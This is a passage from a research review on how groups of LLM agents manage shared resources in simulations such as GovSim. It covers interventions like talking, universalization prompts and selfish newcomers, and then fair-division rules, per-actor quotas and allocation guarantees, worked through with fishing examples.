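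The total harvest should therefore at least exceed the ungoverned arm's catch, counting the runs that collapsed. How close it should come to the maximum is less clear. Rehm's GPT-5.4 Mini agents caught only 70% of what the healthy lake could supply, but that was exactly the 7 tons each needed per round, so their restraint seems harmless. If unharvested stock is valuable in itself, the researcher has to count that value too.

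An intervention can greatly reduce a group's welfare and still fail to change what it was meant to change. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, report that strict governance cut total welfare by more than 40% without making the system safer. Their simulated agents trade with one another and some of the deals do harm, but there is no common pool to exhaust. Their strict scenario also has more hostile agents and different payoffs than their baseline, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of the rules. A clearer result comes from an experiment that varied how much of the expected harm was charged to the agents. When this charge was raised sharply, total welfare fell from 262 to −67, while the expected harmfulness of the accepted deals stayed the same. The charge could not deter the agents because they followed fixed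 scripts.

### Harder conditions

An intervention that works for one model may depend on that model's particular behavior. For a similar reason, *Understanding Multi-Agent LLM Cooperation in the GovSim Framework* (Silverio, Chezan and colleagues, 2026) reran GovSim with small open models such as Phi-4. Mistral Small 4's losses under self-made laws show that changing the model can reverse an intervention's effect.

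Adding a selfish newcomer tests whether agents comply because they have to or because they agree with the rule. Suppose five fishers have promised to take 10 tons each from a full lake of 100 tons, and a sixth arrives who takes 30. Together they catch 80 tons, the remaining 20 double to 40, and the same catches empty the lake the next month. An enforced cap on all six could prevent this, but the promise can't because the newcomer never made it. Ruan and Zhang plan a large-scale version of this test in which 15 hostile agents join halfway through. In their smallest economy, which starts with 50 agents, about 35% would then be hostile. Their design can tolerate only one third, and they acknowledge that its guarantees would no longer hold.

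Scarcity matters because a plentiful resource can survive even under bad rules. Without any governance, all three model families that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested preserved the reserve as long as demand did not exceed the maximum it could replenish. A researcher who tested an intervention only under those conditions would have credited it with preserving a reserve that would have survived anyway. On Rehm's two shrinking lakes, law-making made almost no difference to whether the community survived.

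The full test covers three models under three conditions (normal, with a newcomer, and scarce), which makes nine set-ups. With 59 runs per set-up, the governed arm alone needs 531 runs. Few groups could pay for that, so a realistic study would use a lower floor, or run the largest sample under the condition expected in practice and smaller samples under the other two.

### Why reaching the last round is not enough

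GovSim stops after 12 rounds, and a group can reach that point while its resource is about to collapse. Suppose the lake starts full and the five fishers together take 50.01 tons a month instead of 50. The shortfall is tiny at first, but it roughly doubles every month because the missing fish would have bred. The twelfth month starts with 59 tons. After the fishers take their usual catch, the remaining 9 tons double to 18. GovSim would record full survival and 100% efficiency, even though the same catch would empty the lake in the thirteenth month.

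Agents that know which round is the last also have a reason to stop conserving. If a fisher leaves one ton in the lake in month 11, it doubles to two tons by month 12. But if all five fishers then split whatever is left equally, that fisher gets back only 0.4 tons, so it is better to take the ton in month 11. The lake is then empty by the end of month 11, which makes month 11 effectively the last round, and the same reasoning applies to month 10 and every month before it. Game theorists call this backward induction. It assumes perfectly selfish agents who expect the same of everyone else, and groups that show restraint for 12 months evidently don't follow it all the way. An intervention that holds for 12 rounds may still have succeeded partly because the agents didn't think about the end, which more capable agents might do.

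A researcher can easily detect the slow decline by letting the stock regrow after the final harvest and requiring that it be no lower than at the start. The fishers who take 50.01 tons would fail this test by 82 tons. The incentive to overharvest near a known end is harder to remove. Hiding the number of rounds may not be enough, since a language model could have read about GovSim's 12 months in its training data. A better method is to end each run at random. If every round has a 5% chance of being the last, an agent should count the next round's harvest at 95% of its value, the same weight Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used when they calculated that even self-interested agents could keep the reserve going.

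## Do AI agents exhaust a shared resource when nothing governs them?

In the first GovSim experiments, they usually did. Piatti and colleagues had groups of five agents share a lake, a pasture or a river, with no rules, no fines and nobody in charge. All five agents in a group ran the same language model, and each model played each of the three scenarios five times. The paper counts 15 models, although its list has 16. These are the main results:

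| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |
| Eight weaker models | 0 of 15 each | 1.0 to 1.8 |

An average of 1.0 means that every run collapsed in the first month. The agents harvest before they talk, so most of the weaker models' groups destroyed the resource before their agents had talked at all.

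The three scenarios have the same arithmetic, but the models did better with the lake than with the pasture or the river. Piatti and colleagues suggest this is because a fisher has to think about only one quantity (fish), while a shepherd has to work out how sheep affect grass.

These models are now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. A year later, a reproduction by Curvo and colleagues tested eight of the original models in the lake scenario only, with three runs each. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived every run and the other six survived none, which matched the original pattern. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true survival rate as low as 29%, so the reproduction confirms which models were better but not how reliable they were. Some of its reported catches also look wrong. Llama-2-7B's agents reportedly averaged 30 tons each in runs that ended after a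 month, but five agents sharing a 100-ton lake can average at most 20.

Curvo and colleagues also tried four newer models. Agents running DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, sustained the lake's fish stock for 12 months in every run and caught 99.5% of the maximum. With GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen2.5 models, the stock collapsed almost immediately. So by early 2025, an ungoverned group could manage the lake almost perfectly, depending on the model it ran.

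### Newer models in other games

The more recent studies mostly use harder games, and the agents often do badly in them.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 on the shared energy reserve. Each of four agents has 7.25 kWh of its own electricity to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night, so it is 2.75 kWh short and the group is 11 kWh short. The reserve regrows according to

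growth = r × reserve × (1 − reserve / capacity)

The amount the reserve replaces each round is zero when it is empty or full, and highest when it is half full, at r × capacity / 4. In the scarcest of the main settings, r is 0.611 and the capacity is 60 kWh, so the reserve can replace at most 9.17 kWh a round. To sustain it, the agents would have to do without 1.83 kWh a round between them, or a little under half a kWh each.

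With nothing governing them, groups of AI agents emptied the shared reserve in 29 of 30 runs. Each of the three models played ten runs of 24 rounds. On average, Grok's groups emptied the reserve in round 14, Gemini's in round 17 and GPT's in round 20. The immediate cause was steady overuse rather than a late grab. Over the first 12 rounds, requests averaged 1.21 times the most the reserve could replace. The agents could not talk or see one another's withdrawals. They were warned in the prompt that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but they were not told to protect the reserve. The full study had 180 runs, including a set with faster regrowth and higher demand, in which all three models again ran the reserve down.

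Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied group size in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Running hundreds of language models round by round would be expensive, so they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe strategies in words and then turn them into programs. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. The programs then played a 20-round game in groups of 4 to 256, with 200 samples for each mixture of selfish and group-minded strategies.

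In Willis and colleagues' common-pool game, each of n agents takes either 1/n of the stock or half that much. The stock grows back completely if everyone takes the smaller amount, but is gone for good after one round if everyone takes the larger. The paper reports welfare efficiency instead of survival. Welfare efficiency is the group's total harvest, scaled so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best. Claude's and GPT's group-minded strategies did well at every group size when no other kind of strategy was present. Gemini's did well in groups of four but reached only about 50% in groups of 64. Though meant to be group-minded, Gemini's strategies held back in just 33% of the situations tested, compared with 67% for GPT's.

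They then simulated 512 users who could see how well others' agents were doing and tended to copy the more successful ones. After 2,000 generations, groups of four reached 91% efficiency and groups of 64 only 15%. An agent in a group of 64 bears just 1/64 of the later loss from its own overuse, so selfish strategies earn more than restrained ones and spread. With groups of four, some groups consist entirely of restrained agents, and these earn enough that users copy them. Changing how strongly users imitated success changed the numbers, but larger groups were riskier in every case.

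*Theory of Scene* goes back to GovSim and takes away the conversations. Five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from 2026, played 50 games in each scenario. With an ordinary prompt that asks the agent to reason and then act, they lasted about 5.6 of the 12 rounds on the lake, 2.6 on the pasture and 1.4 on the river. (The paper gives a "survival" percentage whose lowest value is 8.3%, or one round in twelve, so it appears to be the average share of rounds lasted and not the share of runs completed.)

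It would be a mistake to line these results up and conclude that models have got worse since DeepSeek-V3. The games differ too much:

| Study | Can the agents talk? | The most one agent can take in a round | What happens when the resource runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | Yes, after each harvest | The whole stock | Nobody can harvest again |
| *Theory of Scene* | No | As in GovSim | As in GovSim |
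| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | No | What it still needs that night | The grid supplies electricity at a cost |
| Willis and colleagues | No | An equal share of the stock | Nobody can harvest again |

One reckless agent can empty GovSim's lake, but in Willis and colleagues' game a single agent in a group of 64 can never take more than 1/64 of the stock. Run length also matters. On average, none of the three models in the energy study had emptied the reserve by round 12, so many of those runs would have counted as survivals if they had been as short as GovSim's. Payoffs can also reverse what restraint means, as in Borah's game, where the group earns the most by taking nothing.

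Even within one game, the choice of model can determine the outcome, as it did between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on Rehm's healthy lake without laws. Most of the models in the 2026 studies are small and cheap, and Willis and colleagues also kept reasoning effort low to save money, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

### Changing only what agents say or are told

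The easiest interventions change what the agents read or say without changing the game's rules. The most basic one is to let the agents talk. When Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for the four models that survived more than 10% of the time, overuse rose by 22%. The printed formula for their measure, over-usage, doesn't match the published figures, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

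In Piatti and colleagues' study, GPT-4-turbo classified 54% of the agents' statements as negotiation, 45% as information and only 1% as relationships, a category that includes both excuses and punishment. One of the researchers checked 100 statements and agreed with 72% of the labels. The agents usually settled on a limit at or below the sustainable harvest. They hardly ever threatened anyone who broke it, and an agent that had taken too much tended to avoid the subject.

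In Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups, one conversation could prevent collapse, but only if the lake survived the first month, when GPT-4o-mini overfishes. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four running DeepSeek-V3, the others proposed 10 tons each, it agreed, and the lake lasted 12 months in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run in three survived. With three, the lake collapsed after the first month, before the discussion could help. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average, so a well-behaved majority wasn't always enough.

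#### "What if everyone did that?"

Universalization means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Piatti and colleagues turned this into a prompt by adding a sentence to each agent's memory, a warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a given amount. Survival time rose by 4 months on average, and each agent's total catch by 29 tons. The average leaves out two cases that already had the maximum survival time, and Claude 3 Opus, which was too expensive to rerun.

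The reproduction found large gains for some models and none for others:

| Model | Average months without the sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-7B and 13B | 1 | 1 |

This is an impressive result for one sentence, but it is doubtful that moral reasoning caused it. The sentence includes the sustainable limit, already calculated for the current stock. Without the sentence, GPT-4o-mini's agents emptied the lake in a month. With it, each caught exactly 120 tons over the year, or 10 tons a month, which is the correct share. They may have considered what would happen if everyone overfished, or they may have just copied the number. A prompt that asked the question without giving the number would help distinguish these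 explanations. In practice the sentence works like an unenforced quota recommendation, and whoever writes it has to know the growth rate.

#### Telling agents how they are related

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* tells the agents whether they like one another, trust one another's statements or follow one another's suggestions. It used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, with five runs for each arrangement. Among groups of three, those with entirely positive relations scored clearly higher than those with entirely negative relations in 10 of 12 comparisons. Both exceptions involved Qwen-3-32B.

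The benefit of positive relations is much less certain when the baseline is a prompt that doesn't mention relations, which is the more useful comparison. In groups of five, positive relations barely changed GPT-4.1's score, helped Llama-3.3-70B in several arrangements, and sometimes helped and sometimes hurt the other two models. The results also depended on which pairs the prompt mentioned. Llama's score rose by 41 points when the agents were willing to follow their neighbours in a chain, but by only 0.3 points when the same relation connected them in a tree. Because the effect varies this much, it would need testing again for every new model and group. A higher score also doesn't guarantee a fairer group, because a monopoly gets 0.9 out of 1 on this weighted score.

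### A selfish newcomer

An agreement reached by talking binds only the agents that choose to keep it. To test how easily such an agreement breaks, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents manage the resource for three months, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit and not to care about the others. The fifth agent did not know what the others had agreed.

Compared with the ordinary GPT-4o groups, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, the average catch per agent from 66 to 35 tons, and equality from 94.4 to 71.7. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large amount in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it. They could only persuade it, because they had no way to fine or expel it.

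Survival fell from 8 of 15 runs to 5 of 15. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would occur about 46% of the time if the newcomer made no difference, so the survival figures alone are weak evidence that the newcomer had an effect.

The newcomer's late arrival could explain part of the fall in equality. If everyone took 10 tons a month, the newcomer would finish with 90 tons and the others with 120 each, and equality would be about 96. If the five instead emptied the lake in equal parts in the month the newcomer arrived, equality would be about 89. Both figures are well above 71.7, so most of the drop probably comes from how much the newcomer took.

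### Poor foresight or lack of trust?

These collapses have two common explanations. The agents may not foresee how their harvest affects the stock, or they may foresee it and take more anyway because they expect the others to. Information could fix poor foresight, but mistrust requires a way to make promises believable.

Piatti and colleagues favour poor foresight as the explanation for collapse. They gave the models four sets of 150 problems and compared the scores with survival time in GovSim. The best predictor was how often a model chose a sustainable harvest when asked on its own, which accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. No model chose one more than 30% of the time. The correlation is some evidence that this skill prevents collapse, but not proof, because stronger models do better on almost any test.

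The universalization results are better evidence. When told that the limit was 10 tons each, GPT-4o-mini's agents took exactly 10. An agent that didn't trust the others would still gain by taking an eleventh ton, so telling it the limit should change nothing. For that model, and probably for GPT-3.5 and the two Llama-3 models, mistrust can't have been the main obstacle.

Removing the discussion, by contrast, doesn't separate the explanations, because conversation lets agents make promises but also lets the one agent that has done the arithmetic tell the other four. Curvo and colleagues' "trash" scenario is ambiguous too. Housemates must clear away rubbish before it makes the house unlivable, and the researchers describe the mathematics as equivalent to the lake's. Five models that had failed on the lake survived every run, which might mean they could do the arithmetic all along. But clearing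 more rubbish protects the house, whereas catching more fish destroys the lake, so a model that just picks a large number would do well with the trash and badly on the lake.

The strongest evidence for mistrust comes from *Theory of Scene*. Its method asks each agent to work out whether the resource is contested and, if so, to divide it and take one share. Groups using this method lasted 85% of the 12 rounds on average. When agents received the same guidance but had to predict what everyone else would do and choose the best response, groups lasted only 39%. *Theory of Scene* explains that once an agent predicts that others will harvest, it has a reason to harvest first. Foresight also mattered. When the researchers removed the step about whether the resource was contested, agents divided the whole stock instead of the part that could regrow, and survival fell to 58%.

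The energy study fits either explanation. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' calculations, self-interested agents preserve the reserve when they value the next round at 95% of the present one, but run it down at 90%, which makes a benefit ten rounds away worth only 35% of an immediate one. The language models' results were closest to those of agents who value the next round at 90% to 92%. The models behaved as if impatient, but the researchers point out that poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve regrows and failure to coordinate could all produce the same behaviour. Giving the models more time to reason sharply reduced the shortfall for Gemini but made no clear difference for GPT or Grok, so too little reasoning time isn't the whole explanation.

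Poor foresight seems to explain most of the first-month collapses among the weaker models of 2024. Mistrust is probably a larger cause for newer models that can't communicate with one another.

A more direct test would be to tell every agent the sustainable limit and, in half of the runs, also guarantee that the others cannot exceed their shares. If the agents overharvest only without the guarantee, the problem is mistrust. If they keep to the limit either way, they only needed to know what it was. If they overharvest even with the guarantee, they are doing so because each agent gains by taking more than its share, an incentive that neither information nor trust removes.

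## How can a limited harvest be divided fairly, and what can no rule guarantee?

Even if a group knows its sustainable harvest and every agent will keep to its share, the group still has to decide what the shares are. Equal shares, the obvious choice, waste fish on an agent that wants only a few, and they don't account for need or work.

### Three ways to divide a shortage

Economists call a situation a claims problem when several agents' claims on a fixed amount add up to more than that amount. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a rule, which must hand out the whole amount and give each agent no less than zero and no more than they claimed.

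Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara share a lake whose sustainable harvest this month is 60 tons. Ann claims 10 tons, Ben 30 and Cara 60, for a total of 100.

The proportional rule gives everyone the same fraction of their claim. Here the fraction is 60/100, so Ann gets 6 tons, Ben 18 and Cara 36.

Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed:

award = min(claim, λ), with λ set so that the awards add up to the harvest

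An equal split would be 20 tons each, but Ann claimed only 10. That leaves 50 tons for Ben and Cara, so λ is 25 and the awards are 10, 25 and 25.

Constrained equal losses makes everyone give up the same amount, except that nobody goes below zero:

award = max(claim − μ, 0), with μ set so that the awards add up to the harvest

The fishers have to give up 40 tons among them. An equal third is 13.3 tons, which is more than Ann's whole claim of 10, so she gets nothing. Ben and Cara give up the other 30 tons, 15 each, which leaves Ben with 15 tons and Cara with 45.

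The three divisions have Gini coefficients of 0.17 under constrained equal awards, 0.33 under the proportional rule and 0.50 under constrained equal losses. Constrained equal awards always produces the most equal division that gives no one more than they claimed, and it tends to favour small claimants. It is the natural rule for anyone who cares about equality, or about everyone having enough, because it meets the smallest claims in full. The proportional rule follows Aristotle's principle that people should be treated unequally in proportion to their relevant differences. It makes most sense when a claim records something the agent did, such as paying for new fish. Constrained equal losses rests on the idea that everyone should bear the shortage equally, and it favours large claimants. For agents that have to eat, it is dangerous because it can leave the smallest claimants with nothing.

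The proportional rule can also fail them. If each fisher needs 7 tons a month, as in Rehm's game, and has no savings, Ann starves on 6 tons while Cara has 36. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose a compromise that first gives everyone a fixed amount, called the floor, or their full claim if that is smaller. It then divides the rest in proportion to each person's remaining claim. With a floor of 7 tons, 21 tons go out first. The other 39 are split in proportion to remaining claims of 3, 23 and 53 tons, so Ann gets about 8.5 tons in total, Ben 18.4 and Cara 33.2. A floor of zero gives the proportional rule, and the highest possible floor, 25 tons here, gives constrained equal awards. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues point out that fishing quotas often work in a similar way, with a survival allocation for every producer and the rest divided by capacity or past catches.

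### Inflated and divided claims

These divisions are fair only if the claims are honest. Ben could say he needs 60 tons when he needs 30, or Cara could register as two fishers who claim 30 tons each. The table lists the awards to Ann, Ben and Cara, with the awards for Cara's two registrations added together.

| | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claims | 6, 18, 36 | 10, 25, 25 | 0, 15, 45 |
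| Ben claims 60 tons | 4.6, 27.7, 27.7 | 10, 25, 25 | 0, 30, 30 |
| Cara registers twice | 6, 18, 36 | 10, 16.7, 33.3 | 0, 20, 40 |

Ben gains by exaggerating his claim under the proportional rule, and gains even more under constrained equal losses, where he doubles his award. Under constrained equal awards he gains nothing, because everyone whose claim exceeds λ gets λ, however large the claim. Ann could get more by exaggerating, since her claim limits her award. But the extra would help her only if she could use more than 10 tons, and in that case her original claim was too low.

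Fishers can sell any extra fish, so each of them has a use for more. If nobody checks the claims, all three will ask for 60 tons, and each of these rules will give them 20 each. The choice of rule therefore matters only when someone can check the claims against evidence, such as past catches or the number of people a fisher feeds.

Splitting a claim has the opposite pattern. By splitting hers, Cara gains 8.3 tons under constrained equal awards, gains nothing under the proportional rule and loses 5 tons under constrained equal losses. So the rule that best resists exaggeration is the one that rewards extra registrations. A floor also rewards them, because each registration gets its own floor, but the gain is smaller. With the 7-ton floor, Cara would raise her total from 33.2 to 34.4 tons by registering twice.

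### Combining several kinds of claim

So far a claim has been a number of tons, but institutions that allocate scarce goods also have to decide what gives someone a claim. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) describes three common answers. The good can go to whoever is worst off now, whoever will be best off after receiving it, or whoever gains the most from it. For a donated organ, these might be three different patients.

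The philosopher Nicholas Rescher listed seven principles for fair division in 1966: equality, need, ability, effort, productivity, social utility, and supply and demand. He argued that each was inadequate alone, and that to divide something fairly, people had to work out which claims were legitimate in the case at hand and reconcile them. Pitt, Busquets and Riveret (2013), in *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems*, apply this idea to programs that share resources without a central controller. They consider what Rescher called an economy of scarcity, in which there is enough to keep everyone satisfied in the long run but too little to meet every demand at any one time.

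*Distributive Justice* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024), a set of lecture slides, describes a procedure in which a program keeps records on every agent. The program measures equality by how much the agent has received and how often, need by its average demand, contribution by what it has put into the pool, and effort by how many rounds it has been a member. It also records how often the agent took exactly its allocation and how long it headed the group.

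For each kind of claim, the program ranks the agents and gives the lowest-ranked agent 1 point, the next 2 points and so on (a Borda count). It multiplies these points by the claim's weight, then queues the agents by their total points. Starting from the front of the queue, each agent gets everything it asked for until the pool is empty.

The slides' example has three agents, again called Ann, Ben and Cara, and three equally weighted claims. Each agent comes first on one claim. Ann is last on the other two, so she gets 5 points. Ben is second on one and last on the other, so he gets 6. Cara is second on both, so she gets 7 and goes to the front. If only 60 tons are available and she asks for all of them, Ann and Ben get nothing.

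This division is very unequal in a single month, but the order of the queue changes. After a month in which Cara received everything, she ranks lower on equality and the others rank higher. The agents can also change the weights. At the end of each round, every agent ranks the claims, putting first the claim that places it highest in the queue. Claims that score above average in this vote gain weight, and those that score below average lose it. The agents vote purely in their own interest, but all of them have a say, as Ostrom's third principle requires.

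Pitt and Mertzani report experiments with a game in which the agents fill the pool themselves. In each round, an agent contributes something, states its demand, receives an allocation and then takes as much as it chooses from the pool. Some agents cheat by contributing too little or taking too much. The experiments compared four allocation methods: claims with voted weights, claims with fixed weights, rationing, and random allocation. Only voted weights both kept the system going and benefited the rule-abiding agents. Allocations in individual rounds were rather unequal, but the accumulated totals became very equal over 100 rounds.

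This is encouraging, although the slides don't give survival times. They describe the voted weights as fairer than rationing and fixed weights, but don make that claim about random allocation. The comparison would have been useful because a lottery also tends to even out over many rounds, although equal totals don't help an agent that starves before its turn.

*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) reports survival times from a related experiment, which simulated a pool of up to 10,000 units with 100 members and 20 outsiders. The members kept to the rules, but ten of the outsiders stole from the pool. Each member asked for an average of 50 units in nine steps out of ten, so their requests totalled about 4,500 units a step. In bad periods the pool regained at most 3,500.

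Each version ran 100 times for up to 500 steps. When members took resources first come, first served, every pool was empty after about 140 steps. In another version, guards watched the outsiders closely, and every 50 steps an external body chose between equal rations and a queue that met full requests in order. A fifth of those pools lasted more than twice as long. When the members voted on the same choice at every step, all 100 pools lasted to the end, and the agents took out 99.5% of the theoretical maximum.

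The experiment is better evidence for reacting quickly to scarcity than for voting. The external body made its choice by the same process as the members, but less often, and Pitt and colleagues attribute its failure to slowness. An external body that reconsidered at every step might have done just as well.

### What an agent can count on

An agent may want to know how much it is sure to get before it learns what the others want. In the claims problem, suppose nobody may claim more than 60 tons. If Ben claims 30 tons, constrained equal awards guarantees him 20, because three awards of at most λ must add up to 60, so λ is at least 20. The proportional rule guarantees him only 12 tons, which is what he gets if both of the others claim 60, and constrained equal losses guarantees him nothing.

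No rule that treats the fishers alike can guarantee Ben more than 20 tons. If all three claimed 30, the rule would have to guarantee each of them the same amount, and the total would exceed the harvest.

*Tight Guarantees in the Commons* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2026) extends this reasoning to cases where the total depends on the agents. Each of n agents has a type x, a number that might stand for its effort or its demand. The total to divide, W, depends only on the types x₁ to xₙ, not on which agent has which. A guarantee is a minimum share for an agent that depends only on that agent's type and holds whatever the others' types are.

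If all the agents had the same type x, they would all have the same floor, and n times that floor could not exceed the total. So for every type

floor(x) ≤ W(x, x, …, x) / n

The right-hand side is called the unanimity share. It is what an agent would get from an equal split if everyone were like it.

Suppose four fishers work in a crowded bay and together catch 10 × √(total days worked) tons. If each works 4 days, they work 16 days in total and catch 40 tons, or 10 tons each. Therefore, no rule can guarantee more than 10 tons to every fisher who works 4 days.

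Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that a rule can always keep this promise if W is submodular, which here means that an extra day adds less to the catch when the others work more. The proof is short for two fishers. Let a and b be two numbers of days, with b the larger. When one fisher goes from a to b, the catch grows at least as much if the other works a days as it does if the other works b:

W(b, a) − W(a, a) ≥ W(b, b) − W(a, b)

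W(a, b) and W(b, a) are equal, so rearranging and halving gives

W(a, b) ≥ ½W(a, a) + ½W(b, b)

The left side is the actual catch and the right side is the sum of the two unanimity shares, so the catch always covers both shares. Bogomolnaia and Moulin extend the result to any number of agents by induction.

The usual practice of dividing the catch in proportion to days worked breaks the promise. If one fisher works 4 days and the other three work 20 days each, the group works 64 days and catches 80 tons. The first fisher gets 4/64 of that, or 5 tons. That fisher worked no less than before, but the others crowded the bay and lowered everyone's return per day.

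A method called serial sharing protects the fisher from this. It equally divides the 40 tons that the group would have caught if everyone had stopped after 4 days. The other 40 tons go to the three who worked longer. The fisher who worked 4 days gets 10 tons and the others get 23.3 each. Serial sharing also ensures that nobody gets more than they would have caught alone in the bay, which is 20 tons for 4 days of work.

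In such cases there is only one best floor but many possible ceilings, and the choice between them is a moral one. Among the tightest ceilings, only the amount an agent could have caught alone ensures that a fisher who does no work never gets anything.

If returns increase instead, for example because a large net needs many hands, the unanimity share becomes the most an agent can get. It can no longer be a guaranteed minimum, because one fisher working alone catches less than a quarter of what four catch together.

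These are strong results, but Bogomolnaia and Moulin deliberately set incentives aside. Guaranteeing one fisher 10 tons doesn't stop the others from working 20 days each and destroying the stock. The guarantee also depends on the number of agents. If the fisher with 4 days registers as two fishers with 2 days each, the group has five members. Each of the two is then guaranteed 10 × √10 / 5 = 6.3 tons, so the fisher's guaranteed total rises from 10 tons to 12.6 without any more work.

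### One actor with many agents

Software agents, unlike people, can be copied in seconds. Fernandez (2026), in *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems*, studies how this affects fairness. If every agent gets an equal share, an actor running nine of ten agents gets 90% of the resource, and the actor running the other one gets 10%. In general, an actor running m of the N agents gets m/N of the resource. In computer security, creating many identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack.

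First come, first served is no better. Suppose two agents each want all of a day's 1,000 API credits, and one sends its requests a second earlier. It gets everything and the other gets nothing, even though every approval was correct. Fernandez uses a similar example to show that individually correct decisions don't guarantee a fair allocation. His version needs a small correction, because his definition of capacity would leave enough for both agents. In practice, this method rewards fast connections and constant retrying, and it gives an actor with nine agents nine chances to be first.

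Fernandez also claims that no rule can guarantee equal shares between actors if it ignores who owns which agent. His proof is essentially one sentence: such a rule can't tell the actors apart, so it can't correct for the difference in how many agents they own. The proof has a gap, because a rule could ignore ownership and still give half of the harvest to agent number 10. If the small actor owned that agent, the two actors would get equal shares.

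Averaging over all the possible owners closes the gap. Let sᵢ be the share that the rule gives agent i, so the N shares add up to 1. Suppose an actor owns m of the agents, and go through every possible choice of which m they are. The rule ignores ownership, so the shares are the same each time. Each agent belongs to the actor in a fraction m/N of the choices, so the actor's average share is

(m/N) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) = m/N

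If the actor owns nine of the ten agents, no rule that ignores ownership can guarantee that it gets less than 90%. Its average share over the ten possible choices of those nine agents is 90%, so at least one choice must give it 90% or more. With the rule that favours agent 10, the small actor gets 50% if it owns that agent and 5.6% if it owns any other, which averages 10% over the ten possibilities.

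The proof assumes that the agents behave the same whoever owns them. This matters because an actor that splits may also have to divide something else, such as its claim. The proportional rule ignores ownership too, yet Cara gained nothing from registering twice because each registration had only half of her claim. A group can therefore make splitting pointless by basing shares on something that an actor can't multiply by adding agents, such as verified need or money paid in, but not by treating every agent alike.

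### A quota for each actor

Fernandez's remedy gives each of the M actors 1/M of the capacity and counts all of an actor's agents against that quota. The actor with nine agents and the actor with one then each get half of the resource.

He tested this in a simulation with twelve agents, eight of which belonged to one of three actors. That actor got 66.7% of the resource when each agent had its own limit or the agents took turns, and 33.3% when each actor had a quota. As he increased the actor's agents from 1 to 16, its share rose from 20% to 80% under the per-agent rules but stayed at a third under the quota. These figures equal 8/12, 1/3, 1/5 and 16/20, so the simulation confirms that the program follows the formulas but adds little evidence beyond them.

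The same is true of some of the theorems. That an actor gets m/N under equal shares follows immediately from the definition. Another theorem says that a rule blind to ownership can't both guarantee near-equal shares between actors and make splitting unprofitable. Fernandez compares it to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a famous result about the limits of voting rules. But he has already argued that such a rule can't guarantee near-equal shares at all, so adding a second requirement makes no difference. The paper, a single-author preprint, describes a real problem, but its mathematics is slighter than its presentation suggests.

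Equal quotas per actor are also not obviously fair. If one actor runs one agent and another runs nine, the single agent gets 50% of the harvest and the other nine get 5.6% each. Counting actors makes sense if the nine agents are copies that a company started to get more. But if the nine agents serve nine villages and the other agent serves one, people in the nine villages get far less each. The group could then set each actor's quota by the number of people it serves.

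A fixed quota can also go to waste when an actor doesn't need all of it. Applying constrained equal awards to actors instead of agents would solve this. Ann, Ben and Cara would get 10, 25 and 25 tons however many agents each ran, and the part of an equal share that Ann doesn't need would go to the other two.

All of these remedies require the group to know who controls each agent. An actor that can pass as nine actors again gets 90%. Fernandez assumes the list of agents and owners is fixed and correct, and leaves aside agents that join, leave or change hands. A single company that runs every agent can keep such a list easily. On public infrastructure, nobody may be responsible for keeping one, and a company can hide behind subsidiaries.

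Charging for registration can partly replace checking identities, but it is expensive for honest actors. Suppose ten actors share 100 tons a month equally. An actor that registers a second time under a false name gets two of eleven shares, or 18.2 tons instead of 10. To make this unprofitable, the monthly fee for each name would have to be worth more than 8.2 tons, and honest actors would pay it too, out of their 10 tons.

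## Can an allocator that adapts to the state of the resource keep everyone included?

When the same agents share a pool for many rounds, each round's shares affect how much there is to divide in the next, because an agent that gets nothing has nothing to put back. Rules for dividing a single harvest don't account for this effect. A planner, a central allocator that sets each agent's share but not what the agent does with it, can adjust the shares as the resource grows or shrinks.

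Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested this idea on people. The paper is the journal version of their 2024 preprint. Four players share a pool that holds at most 200 units. In each round the planner divides the pool among them, each player keeps some of their share as earnings and returns the rest, and the returned units grow by 40%. If the planner hands out the whole pool,

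next pool = min(200, 1.4 × total returned)

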